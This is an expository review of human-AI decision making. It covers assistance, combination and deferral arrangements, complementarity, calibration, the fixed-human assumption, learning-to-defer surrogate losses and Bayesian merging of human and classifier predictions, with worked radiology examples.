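# How people decide with AI recommendations, and how their performance is modelled

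## How people and machines share a decision

Human-AI decision making is the study of decisions that draw on both a person's judgement and a machine's prediction. Doctors, judges, lenders, child-welfare workers and content moderators now make such decisions. Researchers want to know how good these decisions are, and whether anyone can predict their quality before a hospital or court starts using a system.

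A radiologist reading a chest X-ray might also see an image classifier's estimate from the same X-ray, such as a 30% probability of pneumonia. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) put 227 professional radiologists in roughly this position. Radiologists usually also have the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and a note from the treating doctor, but the classifier has only the image because privacy law and logistics make the other records hard to collect for training.

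Here x is the machine's input (the pixels) and z is hidden information, meaning facts about the case that the person has and the machine lacks (the vital signs, the note). The truth is y, the machine's prediction is m and the person's judgement is h. What the person sees of the machine's output is s, which can be m itself, a warning, a message that the machine has passed the case on, or nothing.

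Agarwal and colleagues used the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as a stand-in for the truth, so y can differ from the patient's actual condition. They did this because most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where a test exists, whether a patient gets it depends on what the radiologist recommended.

### Three arrangements

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares three basic ways the hospital can divide the work. Under assistance, the radiologist sees the machine's recommendation and makes the final decision. Under combination, the radiologist and the machine judge each case separately, and a rule merges the two judgements. Under deferral, each case goes to either the machine or the radiologist to decide alone.

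The merging rule in a combination can be as crude as calling the patient back if either the radiologist or the machine flags a problem. A more refined rule uses Bayes' rule. Suppose past records show that this radiologist reports pneumonia in 80% of the patients who have it and in 10% of those who do not. The machine estimates a 30% probability of pneumonia, and the radiologist reports pneumonia. The merged probability is then (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 77%. The calculation holds only if the radiologist's reports are independent of the machine's output among patients with the same true condition. This is a strong assumption when both use the same image, since a blurred patch may well mislead both.

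In deferral, a component called the rejector decides whether the person or the machine judges each case. Learning to defer means training a system to make this choice, essentially by handing over a case when the person is more likely than the machine to be right. In selective prediction, a closely related method, the system withholds predictions that seem unreliable. A person usually takes over those cases, so many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but a system can withhold predictions without estimating how well the person would do.

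Breast screening has versions of all three arrangements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed thirteen studies and sorted them by how the machine was used. In some clinics the software assists the radiologist by marking suspicious areas during the reading. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and the machine can replace one of them. This is combination, and a person is part of the merging rule because another radiologist settles disagreements. Triage is a form of deferral in which the machine alone clears the lowest-risk images and, in some versions, recalls the highest-risk women, while radiologists read the rest.

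Working systems often mix these. In the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every examination, but the machine's risk score determined how many read it and whether they saw the machine's marks. A system can also mix them for a single patient. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied patients whose breathing failure could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. Their tool could show scores for two of the conditions and a message deferring to the clinician on the third.

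*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general description that also covers the mixtures. For each case, the designer chooses whether to consult a person, what signal s to display, and how to merge h with m. Assistance means always consulting the person, displaying m and keeping h. Combination means always consulting the person, displaying nothing and merging h with m. Deferral means consulting the person on only some cases and keeping h on those.

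### Better than the person, or better than both

Whichever arrangement the hospital picks, it will want to know whether the pair is worth having. *Complementarity* is the demanding standard. Let L be the average loss over a set of cases, for instance the share of wrong decisions. The team achieves complementarity if

L(team) < min { L(person alone), L(machine alone) }.

The definition goes back at least to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which studied whether explanations help a team become more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. Some researchers call the same thing *synergy*. *Augmentation* is the weaker standard, which requires only that L(team) < L(person alone).

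Suppose a radiologist is right on 70% of cases alone and 76% with a machine's advice, while the machine alone is right on 80%. The team has achieved augmentation, because it is six percentage points more accurate than the radiologist alone, but not complementarity, because it is still four points less accurate than the machine alone. Which comparison matters depends on what the hospital is allowed to do. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the machine alone is not an option and the six points are a real gain. If full automation is possible, keeping the radiologist involved has to be justified despite the four-point loss in accuracy.

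Complementarity also has limits as a standard. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that one can compute it only once y is known, so it can't help the radiologist with the current patient. It also measures joint performance only relative to that of the person and the machine alone. A person who is right 40% of the time and a machine that is right 45% of the time achieve complementarity if they are right 50% of the time together, which is no better than random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

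### Why a person might add anything

Even if a machine is more accurate than a radiologist on average, the radiologist can still contribute by using information the machine lacks. Suppose the machine gives a group of patients a 30% probability of pneumonia based on their images. Of these patients, 40% have a fever, and pneumonia is present in 60% of those with a fever and 10% of the others. The machine's figure is correct on average (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3), but if it must give a yes-or-no answer, it will classify them all as not having pneumonia and be wrong about 30% of them. A radiologist who knows their temperatures can diagnose pneumonia only in those with a fever and be wrong about 22%. Further training on images alone cannot close this gap if the images carry no trace of the fever.

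People and machines can also make different errors from the same information, because they process it differently. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* with 25 hypothetical cases. The machine gets 13 wrong and the person 15, but only 5 of these are cases that both get wrong. A team that used the correct answer whenever either member had it would make 5 errors, compared with 13 for the machine alone. To get those 5 cases right, the two would have to work out together an answer that neither had alone.

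A person and a machine may also have different aims. Agarwal and colleagues allow each radiologist to weigh false alarms against missed diseases in her own way. A radiologist who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act when the probability of disease is above 10%, while one who thinks they are equally bad should act only above 50%. A person may therefore contribute a judgement about which mistake matters more in a particular case, which a machine trained only to minimise the number of errors lacks. But an evaluator who counts all errors equally will treat a cautious doctor's deliberate false alarms as poor judgement.

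### Reliance and calibration

None of these advantages is worth much if the radiologist defers to the machine in the wrong places. *Over-reliance* is following the machine when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. The invented radiologist with 70% accuracy can show how the two add up. Suppose her errors and the machine's are statistically independent, and look at 100 cases:

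| Who would be right alone | Cases | Team right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 |
| Only the machine | 24 | 15 |
| Only the radiologist | 14 | 5 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 |

She rejected the machine's answer 9 times when only the machine was right, which is under-reliance. She gave up her own answer 9 times when only she was right, which is over-reliance. She corrected 5 of the machine's wrong answers and overrode 9 of its right ones, so the team's score was 80 + 5 − 9 = 76. The 6 cases that both got wrong are hard to classify, because she agreed with a wrong machine but would have erred without it. Ferrario and colleagues define *appropriate reliance* by the person's initial judgement. Reliance is appropriate if she was initially wrong and followed correct advice, or was initially right and ignored incorrect advice. To apply that test, an experimenter needs to know what she would have said alone.

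Good reliance is easier if the machine's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. This property is called *calibration*, and it means that of all the patients given 30%, 30% turn out to have pneumonia. Nalisnick and colleagues define it exactly by sorting cases into groups. A prediction is calibrated for a grouping if the probability stated for each case equals the frequency of the condition in that case's group. How useful a calibrated prediction is depends on how fine the groups are. If one woman in a hundred has breast cancer, a tool that gives every woman a 1% probability is perfectly calibrated for the single group "everyone", but useless for identifying who has cancer. If every distinct x forms its own group, a calibrated machine is the best predictor anyone could build from x. Even that machine can be miscalibrated within groups that the radiologist can tell apart using information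 missing from x, as with the feverish patients above.

### The fixed-human assumption

To estimate in advance how a deferral system would perform, a developer usually collects radiologists' past judgements and runs the machine on the same X-rays, which gives her h, m and y for every case. She then applies the rejector, uses h for the cases it defers to the radiologist and m for the rest, and counts the errors. According to Jabbour and colleagues, most evaluations of selective prediction have worked this way.

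The count is right only under the *fixed-human assumption*, that the radiologists would have judged the same way inside the system. The developer uses P(h | x), the distribution of the person's judgements given the machine's input, although the true distribution may be P(h | x, s). The assumption allows for inconsistency, since the same radiologist may read the same image differently on two days, and for hidden information, which P(h | x) averages over. It does not allow the distribution to shift because of the system or the passage of time. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, observed that most earlier work either made this assumption or modelled the person as a maximiser of expected utility, and Gao and colleagues still find it in many theoretical models.

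It has three parts, which are worth keeping separate.

The recommendation does not affect the person: P(h | x, s = m) = P(h | x). A radiologist who sees "30%" reports what she would have reported without it.

This assumes that being told the machine has deferred doesn't change how the person decides: P(h | x, s = "the machine has deferred") = P(h | x). She sees no prediction, but knowing that the case is now hers might make her look harder, or she might take it as a hint that nothing much is wrong. In their experiment, Bondi and colleagues separately varied whether people saw the prediction and whether they were told of the deferral.

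The model assumes that the person does not change over time, so P_t(h | x) = P(h | x) for every t, where t is the position of a case in the sequence she judges. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) replaces this fixed distribution with one that depends on t, and gives the example of a radiologist who tires over a long shift. Months of work with a machine might also change her, through practice, growing trust or loss of skill. The same notation covers all of these changes, but they would probably need different remedies.

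Each part can fail while the others hold. A radiologist may ignore the displayed probability and still read scans less accurately at 6 p.m. than at 9 a.m. Another may rely on the machine equally on her first case and her thousandth. A content moderator who never sees the machine's prediction cannot be influenced by it, but may still treat a post differently knowing that the prediction was uncertain.

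The arrangements can also fail in different ways. Assistance is meant to affect the radiologist's decision, so predicting its results requires a *response model*, which predicts h from the case and from s. In a combination, the hospital can hide m until the radiologist has committed herself, and the main concern is then change over time. Deferral relies on the assumption that the handover itself does not change the radiologist's decision. If the system displays m when it passes a case on, the recommendation must not change her decision either. If these assumptions are wrong, deferral can lower accuracy where it was expected to raise it. Suppose that on some group of cases the radiologists' past accuracy was 75% and the machine's is 70%, so the rejector hands those cases over. If radiologists who know that the machine passed the case on are right only 65% of the time, every such handover lowers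 the expected accuracy, but the developer's simulation will still show a gain.

Assuming that people perform the same when a machine changes their workload can be reasonable, because it lets researchers simulate more ways of using the machine than they could test in a trial. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) compared seventeen ways of using one machine in a Scottish screening service, where a randomised trial could have covered one or two. Only one of the seventeen ran live from end to end, and the rest relied at least partly on simulation. They acknowledge that the simulations could not fully capture changes in the readers' behaviour, and that they assumed a different workload would not affect reading performance.

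### What different evidence can show

Records of judgements people made without the machine can show how often people err, on which cases, and whether the machine errs on the same ones. Controlled experiments that randomly assign what each person sees can show whether s changes h and by how much, though usually on prepared cases where no patient is at risk. Records from courts, clinics and welfare agencies can show what people do with a recommendation when the consequences are real. However, these records have selective labels, meaning that the outcome is known only for some decisions. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Studies that follow the same people over many cases can show whether their judgement drifts with repeated use and, if there is a comparison group without the machine, whether the machine causes the drift.

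## Learning to defer: the theory of sending each case to a person or a machine

Learning to defer grew out of an older idea called the *reject option*, which lets a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace it to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied the tradeoff between a classifier's accuracy and the share of cases it rejects.

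Say that a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If the machine answers, its best choice is the class with the highest probability given x, and it will be wrong with a probability of 1 minus that figure. Rejecting is cheaper when

max_k P(y = k | x) < 1 − c,

where k runs over the possible classes. With c = 0.2, the machine should answer only if it is at least 80% sure.

The price c is the same for every case. That would make sense if rejected X-rays went to a flawless panel that charged a flat fee, but they usually go to a radiologist who is better at some cases than at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore replaced c with the loss of the person who takes over. Let r = 1 if the case goes to the person and r = 0 if the machine decides. The loss on one case is then

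(1 − r) · loss(m, y) + r · loss(h, y),

whereas under the reject option the last part is r · c. They called the training of such a system learning to defer, and they proved that the reject option is the special case in which the person's loss is the same on every case.

Their example is a machine that detects melanoma but often misses melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, it should hand the doctor any case that might be one of these. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the machine should decide despite its uncertainty. Conversely, if the doctor knows some illness well, the machine should hand over even cases it is fairly sure about. Likewise, if the doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased machine should probably hand over fewer of that group's cases.

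Madras and colleagues simulated the human decision makers because data on real decisions were hard to get. One was accurate but ignored fairness, one was heavily biased, and one was inconsistent, with accuracy that varied between subgroups and was lower overall than the machine's. They report that learning to defer improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system in all three scenarios.

### The deferral loss and the best rule

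Mozannar and Sontag put the problem in the form that most later work uses. If every error costs 1 and every correct decision costs nothing (the *0-1 loss*), the deferral loss is

L(m, r) = E{ (1 − r(x)) · 1(m(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · 1(h ≠ y) },

where the pair (x, y) comes from the population of cases and h comes from P(h | x, y). E stands for the average, and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Each case contributes the error of whoever decides it, so L is simply the team's error rate. A hospital that wants to charge for the radiologist's time can add a cost to the second term.

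To find the best rule, take all the cases that share the same x. If the machine decides them, it should choose the most probable class, and its error rate is 1 − max_k P(y = k | x). If the person decides them, the error rate is 1 − P(h = y | x). The rejector should therefore defer when

P(h = y | x) > max_k P(y = k | x).

When the person and the machine are equally likely to be wrong, either can decide the case. The rule is the same as the reject option's, except that the person's chance of error on similar cases replaces the fixed penalty c.

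For the earlier patients with a 30% probability of pneumonia, the machine is right 70% of the time and a radiologist who knows their temperatures is right 78% of the time. The rejector should send these patients to the radiologist. It can do so without data on who has a fever, because it requires only her average accuracy on such patients.

Nalisnick and colleagues write P(h = y | x) as the sum over classes of P(y = k | x) · P(h = k | x), which is correct only if h and y are independent given x. For the patients above, the sum is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 54%, because it leaves out the radiologist's knowledge of who has a fever. The sum is a weighted average of the class probabilities, so it can never exceed the largest of them. A person with no hidden information therefore can't beat the best possible classifier built on x, and with that classifier there would never be a need to defer to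 her. Actual classifiers fall short of that ideal when data are scarce or the model is too simple, which is a second reason to defer.

Now suppose the machine can tell from x whether a case belongs to group A or group B, and all cases within each group look equally hard.

| | Group A (30% of cases) | Group B (70% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 70% right | 95% right | 87.5% right |
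| Person alone | 80% right | 90% right | 87.0% right |
| Person decides A, machine decides B | 80% right | 95% right | 90.5% right |

The rule sends group A to the person, who is right on 80% of those cases compared with the machine's 70%. It leaves group B to the machine, which is right on 95% compared with the person's 90%. The team is therefore right on 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 95% = 90.5% of cases, which is 3 percentage points better than the machine alone and 3.5 better than the person alone. This is complementarity, achieved without either of them becoming more accurate.

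### Training a system to defer

A developer cannot simply minimise L on her records. Training a neural network means changing its parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A count of errors gives no such direction, because most small changes flip no decision and leave the count the same, while the occasional change that flips one makes the count jump. A second difficulty is that the best classifier depends on which cases the rejector leaves to it, and the best rejector depends on how good the classifier is.

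The usual way round this is a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that the developer minimises in place of the error count. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating deferral as one more class. With K classes, the network produces K + 1 scores, and the standard softmax function turns them into positive numbers p_1, ..., p_K and p_d that add up to 1. The number p_d belongs to deferral, and the system defers when it is the largest. The loss on one training case is

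−log p_y − 1(h = y) · log p_d.

The first term falls as the network puts more weight on the true class. The second term falls as the network puts more weight on deferring, but it is included only for cases the person got right. Training therefore pushes the network towards the true class on every case, and also towards deferring on the cases the person got right.

Why should minimising this lead to the best rule? Let a = P(h = y | x). Averaged over the cases that share x, the loss gives −log p_k a weight of P(y = k | x) and −log p_d a weight of a. The weights add up to 1 + a, and the average is lowest when each p is proportional to its weight:

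p_k = P(y = k | x) / (1 + a) and p_d = a / (1 + a).

So p_d is the largest number exactly when a exceeds the highest class probability. With two classes, the numbers for group A are 0.39 and 0.17 for the classes and 0.44 for deferral, so the system defers. For group B, they are 0.50 and 0.03 for the classes and 0.47 for deferral, so the machine decides.

A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions, on the whole population, gives a classifier and rejector that also minimise the true loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent and that the loss used by Madras and colleagues, extended to many classes, is not. The difference showed up on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where a system trained with their own version of the older loss learned never to defer. The classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the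 person's stayed constant, so deferring always looked worse on the training data.

A simpler method is to train the classifier as if there were no person, estimate separately how often the classifier and the person are right, and compare the two estimates. Mozannar and Sontag show that this is also consistent, but the classifier cannot adapt to the person. They illustrate this with a majority group that the person classifies perfectly and a minority group that a straight line could separate. A linear classifier trained on everyone is fitted to both groups and probably separates neither. If the developer trains the classifier and the rejector together, the classifier can ignore the majority and fit the minority, and the team makes as few errors as the best possible rule.

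The simpler method also needs more data, because it trains two networks. With 2,000 training images and a simulated person who recognised five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the others, it reached 62.3% accuracy, against 70.1% for the surrogate. A more realistic simulated person, whose answers were drawn from those crowdworkers had given to the same images, was right about 95.2% of the time. With those answers for only 5,000 images, a team trained with the surrogate scored 96.3%. The simpler method scored 95.1%, about the same as the simulated person alone. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, later analysed the benefit of adapting the classifier to the person, and designed ways to reduce the number of answers needed by choosing which cases to ask the person about.

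Deferring to a person can change the gap in error rates between groups as well as overall accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a moderator who judged tweets in African-American English and other tweets almost equally well. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets as hateful or offensive more often when they were in African-American English, and its false-positive rates for the two groups differed by 0.226. Combining the classifier with this moderator by the simpler method widened the gap to 0.449. Their own surrogate did not do significantly better on this measure. A hospital or platform that cares about such gaps has to measure them for the combined system, because it can't infer them from the classifier and the person separately.

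### What consistency leaves out

Consistency concerns which option the system picks and doesn't guarantee that the numbers behind the choice are meaningful. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that with Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate they often aren't. Since p_d = a / (1 + a) at the minimum, the person's estimated accuracy is a = p_d / (1 − p_d), which is above 1 whenever p_d is above one half. That can't happen at the exact minimum, but the softmax function doesn't prevent it in a trained network.

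In their test on CIFAR-10, the simulated person was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. For 39.4% of the test images, the network estimated the person's chance of being right at more than 100%. Even after they capped those values at 100%, the estimates differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 7.58 percentage points.

Their remedy was to replace the single softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions: is it class 1, is it class 2, and so on, and finally, is the person right? Let φ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)), which is small when the score u is large and positive. With scores g_1, ..., g_K for the classes and g_d for the person, the *one-vs-all* loss on a case is

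φ(g_y) + Σ_{k ≠ y} φ(−g_k) + 1(h = y) · φ(g_d) + 1(h ≠ y) · φ(−g_d).

The last two terms are an ordinary yes-or-no prediction of whether the person is right, so the estimate 1 / (1 + e^(−g_d)) always lies between 0 and 1. The average discrepancy fell to 3.01 points. The new loss is also consistent, and in experiments the system was about as accurate as before, or more so. However, the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. That drawback seems acceptable for a hospital that wants to know how risky a handover is, although the best rule places further requirements on the rejector's calibration.

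Consistency also gives no guarantee when the developer chooses from a limited family of functions, as developers always do. Mozannar and Sontag's own experiments showed signs of this. With linear models on simulated data, the consistent version of their surrogate only matched the simpler method. An inconsistent version, modified to ignore the true class whenever the person was right, did 6.4 points better.

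Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, explained why. Suppose some linear classifier and some linear rejector would together make no errors at all. The surrogates available at the time could still fail to find them. When the person is right, the 2020 loss is −log p_y − log p_d, which is smallest when the two numbers are equal. The network must keep trying to fit the true class even on cases that it is going to hand over, and a linear model has no capacity to spare for that. They proposed

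−2 log( p_y + 1(h = y) · p_d )

instead. If the person is right, this loss is zero as long as p_y and p_d add up to 1, in whatever proportion, so the classifier is free to neglect what the person can do. For linear models and many neural networks, minimising it on the whole population finds a perfect pair if the chosen family contains one. They could neither prove nor disprove that it is also consistent in the ordinary sense, and in 2023 they called it an open problem to find a surrogate with both properties. Work on this has continued, including a paper that *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) cites under the title *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*.

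Mozannar and colleagues also proved that learning to defer is computationally hard in itself, so bad surrogates are not the only source of difficulty. A computer can quickly find an error-free linear classifier if one exists, but once deferral is added, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even slightly better than 50% error, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (that NP and RP differ) is false. The proof uses the case of a person who always answers "no". The team's answer is then "yes" only where the rejector keeps the case and the classifier predicts "yes". This region is the overlap of two half-spaces, which earlier work had shown to be hard to learn.

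The linear problem is hard in general, but it may still be solvable for a particular clinic with a thousand records. Mozannar and colleagues restated it as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training case has one yes-or-no variable for whether the rejector defers it and another for whether the classifier gets it wrong. Commercial software can then minimise the actual error count without a surrogate. On simulated data with 1,000 training cases, where the best achievable error was 7.5%, this exact method had an error of 11.2% on new cases, compared with 17.8% for their new surrogate and 21.4% for the best older method. The developer can also add hard limits, such as a cap on the share of cases that go to the radiologist or equal error rates across demographic groups in the training data. The method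 handles only linear models and moderately sized data sets, so anything larger still requires a surrogate.

### Several people

A hospital usually has more than one radiologist, and the rule extends to all of them. Radiologist j has a chance P(h_j = y | x) of being right on cases like x, and each case should go to the radiologist or machine with the highest chance, after allowing for the cost of each one's time. In principle, the developer needs to know how each radiologist would have judged each training case. Madras and colleagues suggested pooling judgements from many people instead, because people tend to err in similar ways, but the rejector can't use a pooled estimate to choose between radiologists.

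Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, studied how to divide cases between an algorithm and several people when the training data has no correct labels. For example, a lender who offered a customer one interest rate knows the profit at that rate but not at any other. The researchers trained a decision policy and a router together on records of past actions and their results, and the router could send different cases to different people. They also proposed sending cases unlike anything in the training data to a person, because people may handle unfamiliar cases better. In tests on real human responses and partly synthetic data, the combination did better than the people or the algorithm alone.

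Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 concerns practical conditions that the basic rule ignores. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* covers deferral with a limited budget for experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on deferring to the top k experts instead of a single one, and a 2025 paper on missing expert judgements and workload control. Workload control matters because the basic rule would overload the best radiologist by sending her every difficult case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) explores alternatives to surrogates that add each expert as an extra option for the network.

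*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) drops the assumption of a fixed set of experts. Mou and colleagues describe this line of work as learning on the job, where the available experts and their reliability may change from round to round and the system gets feedback only on the choice it made. A different extension, expert-conditional advice, gives the expert advice as well as the case, which puts something into s in the notation used here. The more a deferral system shows the person, the less safely a developer can assume that she will judge as she did when it showed her nothing.

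### The fixed human in the loss

Most of these methods treat the person as fixed. Madras and colleagues call her "a fixed, unknown black-box", and Mozannar and colleagues model her as a fixed function of the information she has. The deferral loss makes this assumption in its second term, r(x) · 1(h ≠ y), where r is the rejector and h is the person's decision. Mozannar and Sontag draw h from P(h | x, y), which does not include r. The term therefore counts the person's errors on the cases the rejector sends her, but it assumes she decides those cases as she would if there were no rejector.

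If the handover affects the person's decision h, then h should be drawn from P(h | x, y, s). The rejector should compare the machine's highest class probability with the probability that the person is correct after the machine defers, P(h = y | x, s = "the machine has deferred"). Records of unaided work do not contain this probability.

In the two-group example, suppose that being handed group A lowers the person's accuracy there from 80% to 68%, perhaps because she takes the handover as a sign that the case is hopeless. The team is then right on 0.3 × 68% + 0.7 × 95% = 86.9% of cases, which is worse than the machine alone (87.5%) and slightly worse than the person alone (87.0%). The developer's calculation still gives 90.5%, because it uses the original 80%.

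Handing a group of cases to a person beats leaving them to the machine only if the person, once handed them, is right more often than the machine would have been. For group A, the break-even point is therefore 70%, the machine's accuracy on that group. The size of the group affects how much the team gains or loses, but not the break-even point. In the example, the person's accuracy can fall up to ten points below her record before the handover does harm. In a group where her record is only two points better than the machine's, a small drop caused by being handed the cases would be enough. Being handed the cases could also make her more accurate, and the team would then do better than the records predict.

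Training the classifier and the rejector together makes it more harmful to misjudge the person's accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a classifier trained to complement the person may have a high error rate on the cases it defers, because the loss doesn't require it to do well on them. If the person then does worse than expected on group A, the hospital can't just give the group back to the machine, whose accuracy there may be well below the 70% it would have reached if trained to work alone. They offer a version of their loss with an added term that makes the classifier fit every case. This version gives up the guarantee of finding a perfect pair, but it is probably worth using if a hospital is unsure how its radiologists will react.

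A good practical reason for the assumption is that it makes the problem learnable from existing labels. A developer with the triple (x, h, y) for each past case can calculate the loss of every possible rejector from the same records, and training tries out a very large number of them. Without the assumption, h might change with each rejector, and she would have to test each candidate with real radiologists. If people react only to the fact that a case was handed over, she would need to collect just one new set of judgements, on cases marked as deferred. But if their reaction depends on how often the system defers, or on which cases it tends to pass on, every retraining could change the judgements she is training on.

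The assumption may also hold when deferral is silent. If the X-rays that the machine leaves undecided appear in the radiologist's ordinary worklist with no prediction or mark, she has no message to react to. Even when it is not silent, deferral removes one source of influence, because the person need not see a recommendation. Mozannar and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer deferral, since people tend to over-rely on a machine's second opinion. Bondi and colleagues included silent deferral as one condition of their experiment.

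The radiologist's performance may change under deferral even if nobody tells her where her cases come from. In the example, her records come from a worklist where 30% of cases belonged to group A, but under deferral all of her cases do. A full day of hard cases may tire her sooner or change her sense of how common the disease is. The deferral is also difficult to hide when the staff know that a machine handles the rest.

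Mou and colleagues let the person's judgements vary with a case's position t in the sequence, and sum the deferral loss over all t. The best rule has the same form as before, but with P_t(h = y | x) on the left-hand side, so the rejector may defer an X-ray to the person at nine in the morning and leave an identical one to the machine at six in the evening. In their main version, the network's input also includes the person's most recent known result (right or wrong), which is available only for deferred cases.

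They tested this with simulated people whose accuracy followed curves taken from three real image annotators. Over a sequence of 50 images, the system's average accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than with a rejector that ignored time. Gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning the usual time pattern. Feedback on recent results added at most about a third of a point when the person followed that pattern. For chest X-rays, they simulated a radiologist who tired over the working week, and exaggerated the decline so that differences between the methods would show.

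The rejector in these experiments adapts to the person, but its choices do not affect her accuracy, which depends only on t. She tires just as fast if the system hands her five of the 50 images as if it hands her all of them. Mou and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhang and others in which accuracy depends on how many cases the person has already handled, so each handover affects how well she will judge the next one.

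## When a team can do better than its best member

Deferral uses only one judgement per case. If a radiologist and a machine both judge every X-ray, the hospital can combine their answers, and the combined answer can be more accurate than either alone. Formal results on when this happens differ mainly in what they assume about how the person's errors relate to the machine's.

### Merging a label with a probability

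A machine usually gives a probability for each class, while a person just names one. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, derived the general rule behind the earlier pneumonia calculation, in which a radiologist's report raised the machine's 30% to 77%. They did without the person's own confidence because people need time to state it and often get it wrong. By Bayes' rule,

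P(y = k | h, m) ∝ P(h | y = k, m) · P(y = k | m),

where m is the machine's whole list of class probabilities and ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the values add up to 1". The first factor is hard to estimate, because it covers how the person answers for every possible output of the machine. But if h and m are independent given y, it shrinks to P(h | y = k). A developer can estimate that from a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true class. The rule becomes

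P(y = k | h = i, m) = φ_ik · m_k / Σ_j φ_ij · m_j,

where φ_ik is the share of class-k cases that the person labels i, and m_k is the machine's calibrated probability for class k.

Suppose the machine assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two classes, and a person who is right 80% of the time in either class picks the second. The products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the merged probability of the second class is 0.32 / 0.44, or 0.73. If she had picked the first class, its merged probability would be 0.48 / 0.56, or 0.86. This is higher than both the machine's 0.6 and her own 0.8 because agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence than either source alone.

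Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of images that crowdworkers had labelled. On CIFAR-10, the person was wrong 4.62% of the time, the classifier 6.10% and the combination 2.85%. On deliberately distorted photographs in sixteen classes, the figures were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. In both tests, adding a classifier that was worse than the person removed about a third of the person's errors or more. A confusion matrix for sixteen classes has 256 entries, but as few as ten labelled images were enough to estimate the rule effectively when they started from a rough guess that the person is right about as often as the classifier.

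### When the two are not independent

Kerrigan and colleagues did not expect independence to hold exactly, but they found only weak dependence in their two datasets. Independence fails more seriously once the person has seen m.

Suppose she copies the machine on a random half of cases and uses her own judgement on the rest. The machine again gives 0.6 to the first class, and she answers "first". She would do so with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the first class is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the second is. Her agreement is now weaker evidence, and the correct merged probability is (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6), or 0.69. A hospital that still uses her unaided 80% will compute 0.86, because it counts the machine's opinion twice. If she disagrees with the machine, the old answer of 0.73 is still correct, because she disagrees only when she uses her own judgement.

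Hiding m from her prevents copying, but she and the machine may still rely on the same image. If the machine gives the exact P(y | x) and she has no hidden information, her answer adds nothing, and the best merged probability is the machine's own. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the rule still moves away from that probability whenever her answers are informative about y. In the example, it would raise a correct probability of 0.4 to 0.73.

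A better machine can therefore make the merged prediction worse. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by varying how well a classifier was calibrated and merging each version with human labels. On the distorted photographs, the best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. They also merged classifiers with simulated people on pictures of skin lesions. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination when the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but the worst-calibrated one gave the most accurate combination when the simulated person saw the same picture as the classifier. Merging is probably most useful, then, when the doctor and the machine use different information.

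### Where the errors fall

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) developed a broader Bayesian framework for modelling and combining human and machine predictions. The performance of any such combination depends on how far apart the members' accuracies are and how much their errors coincide.

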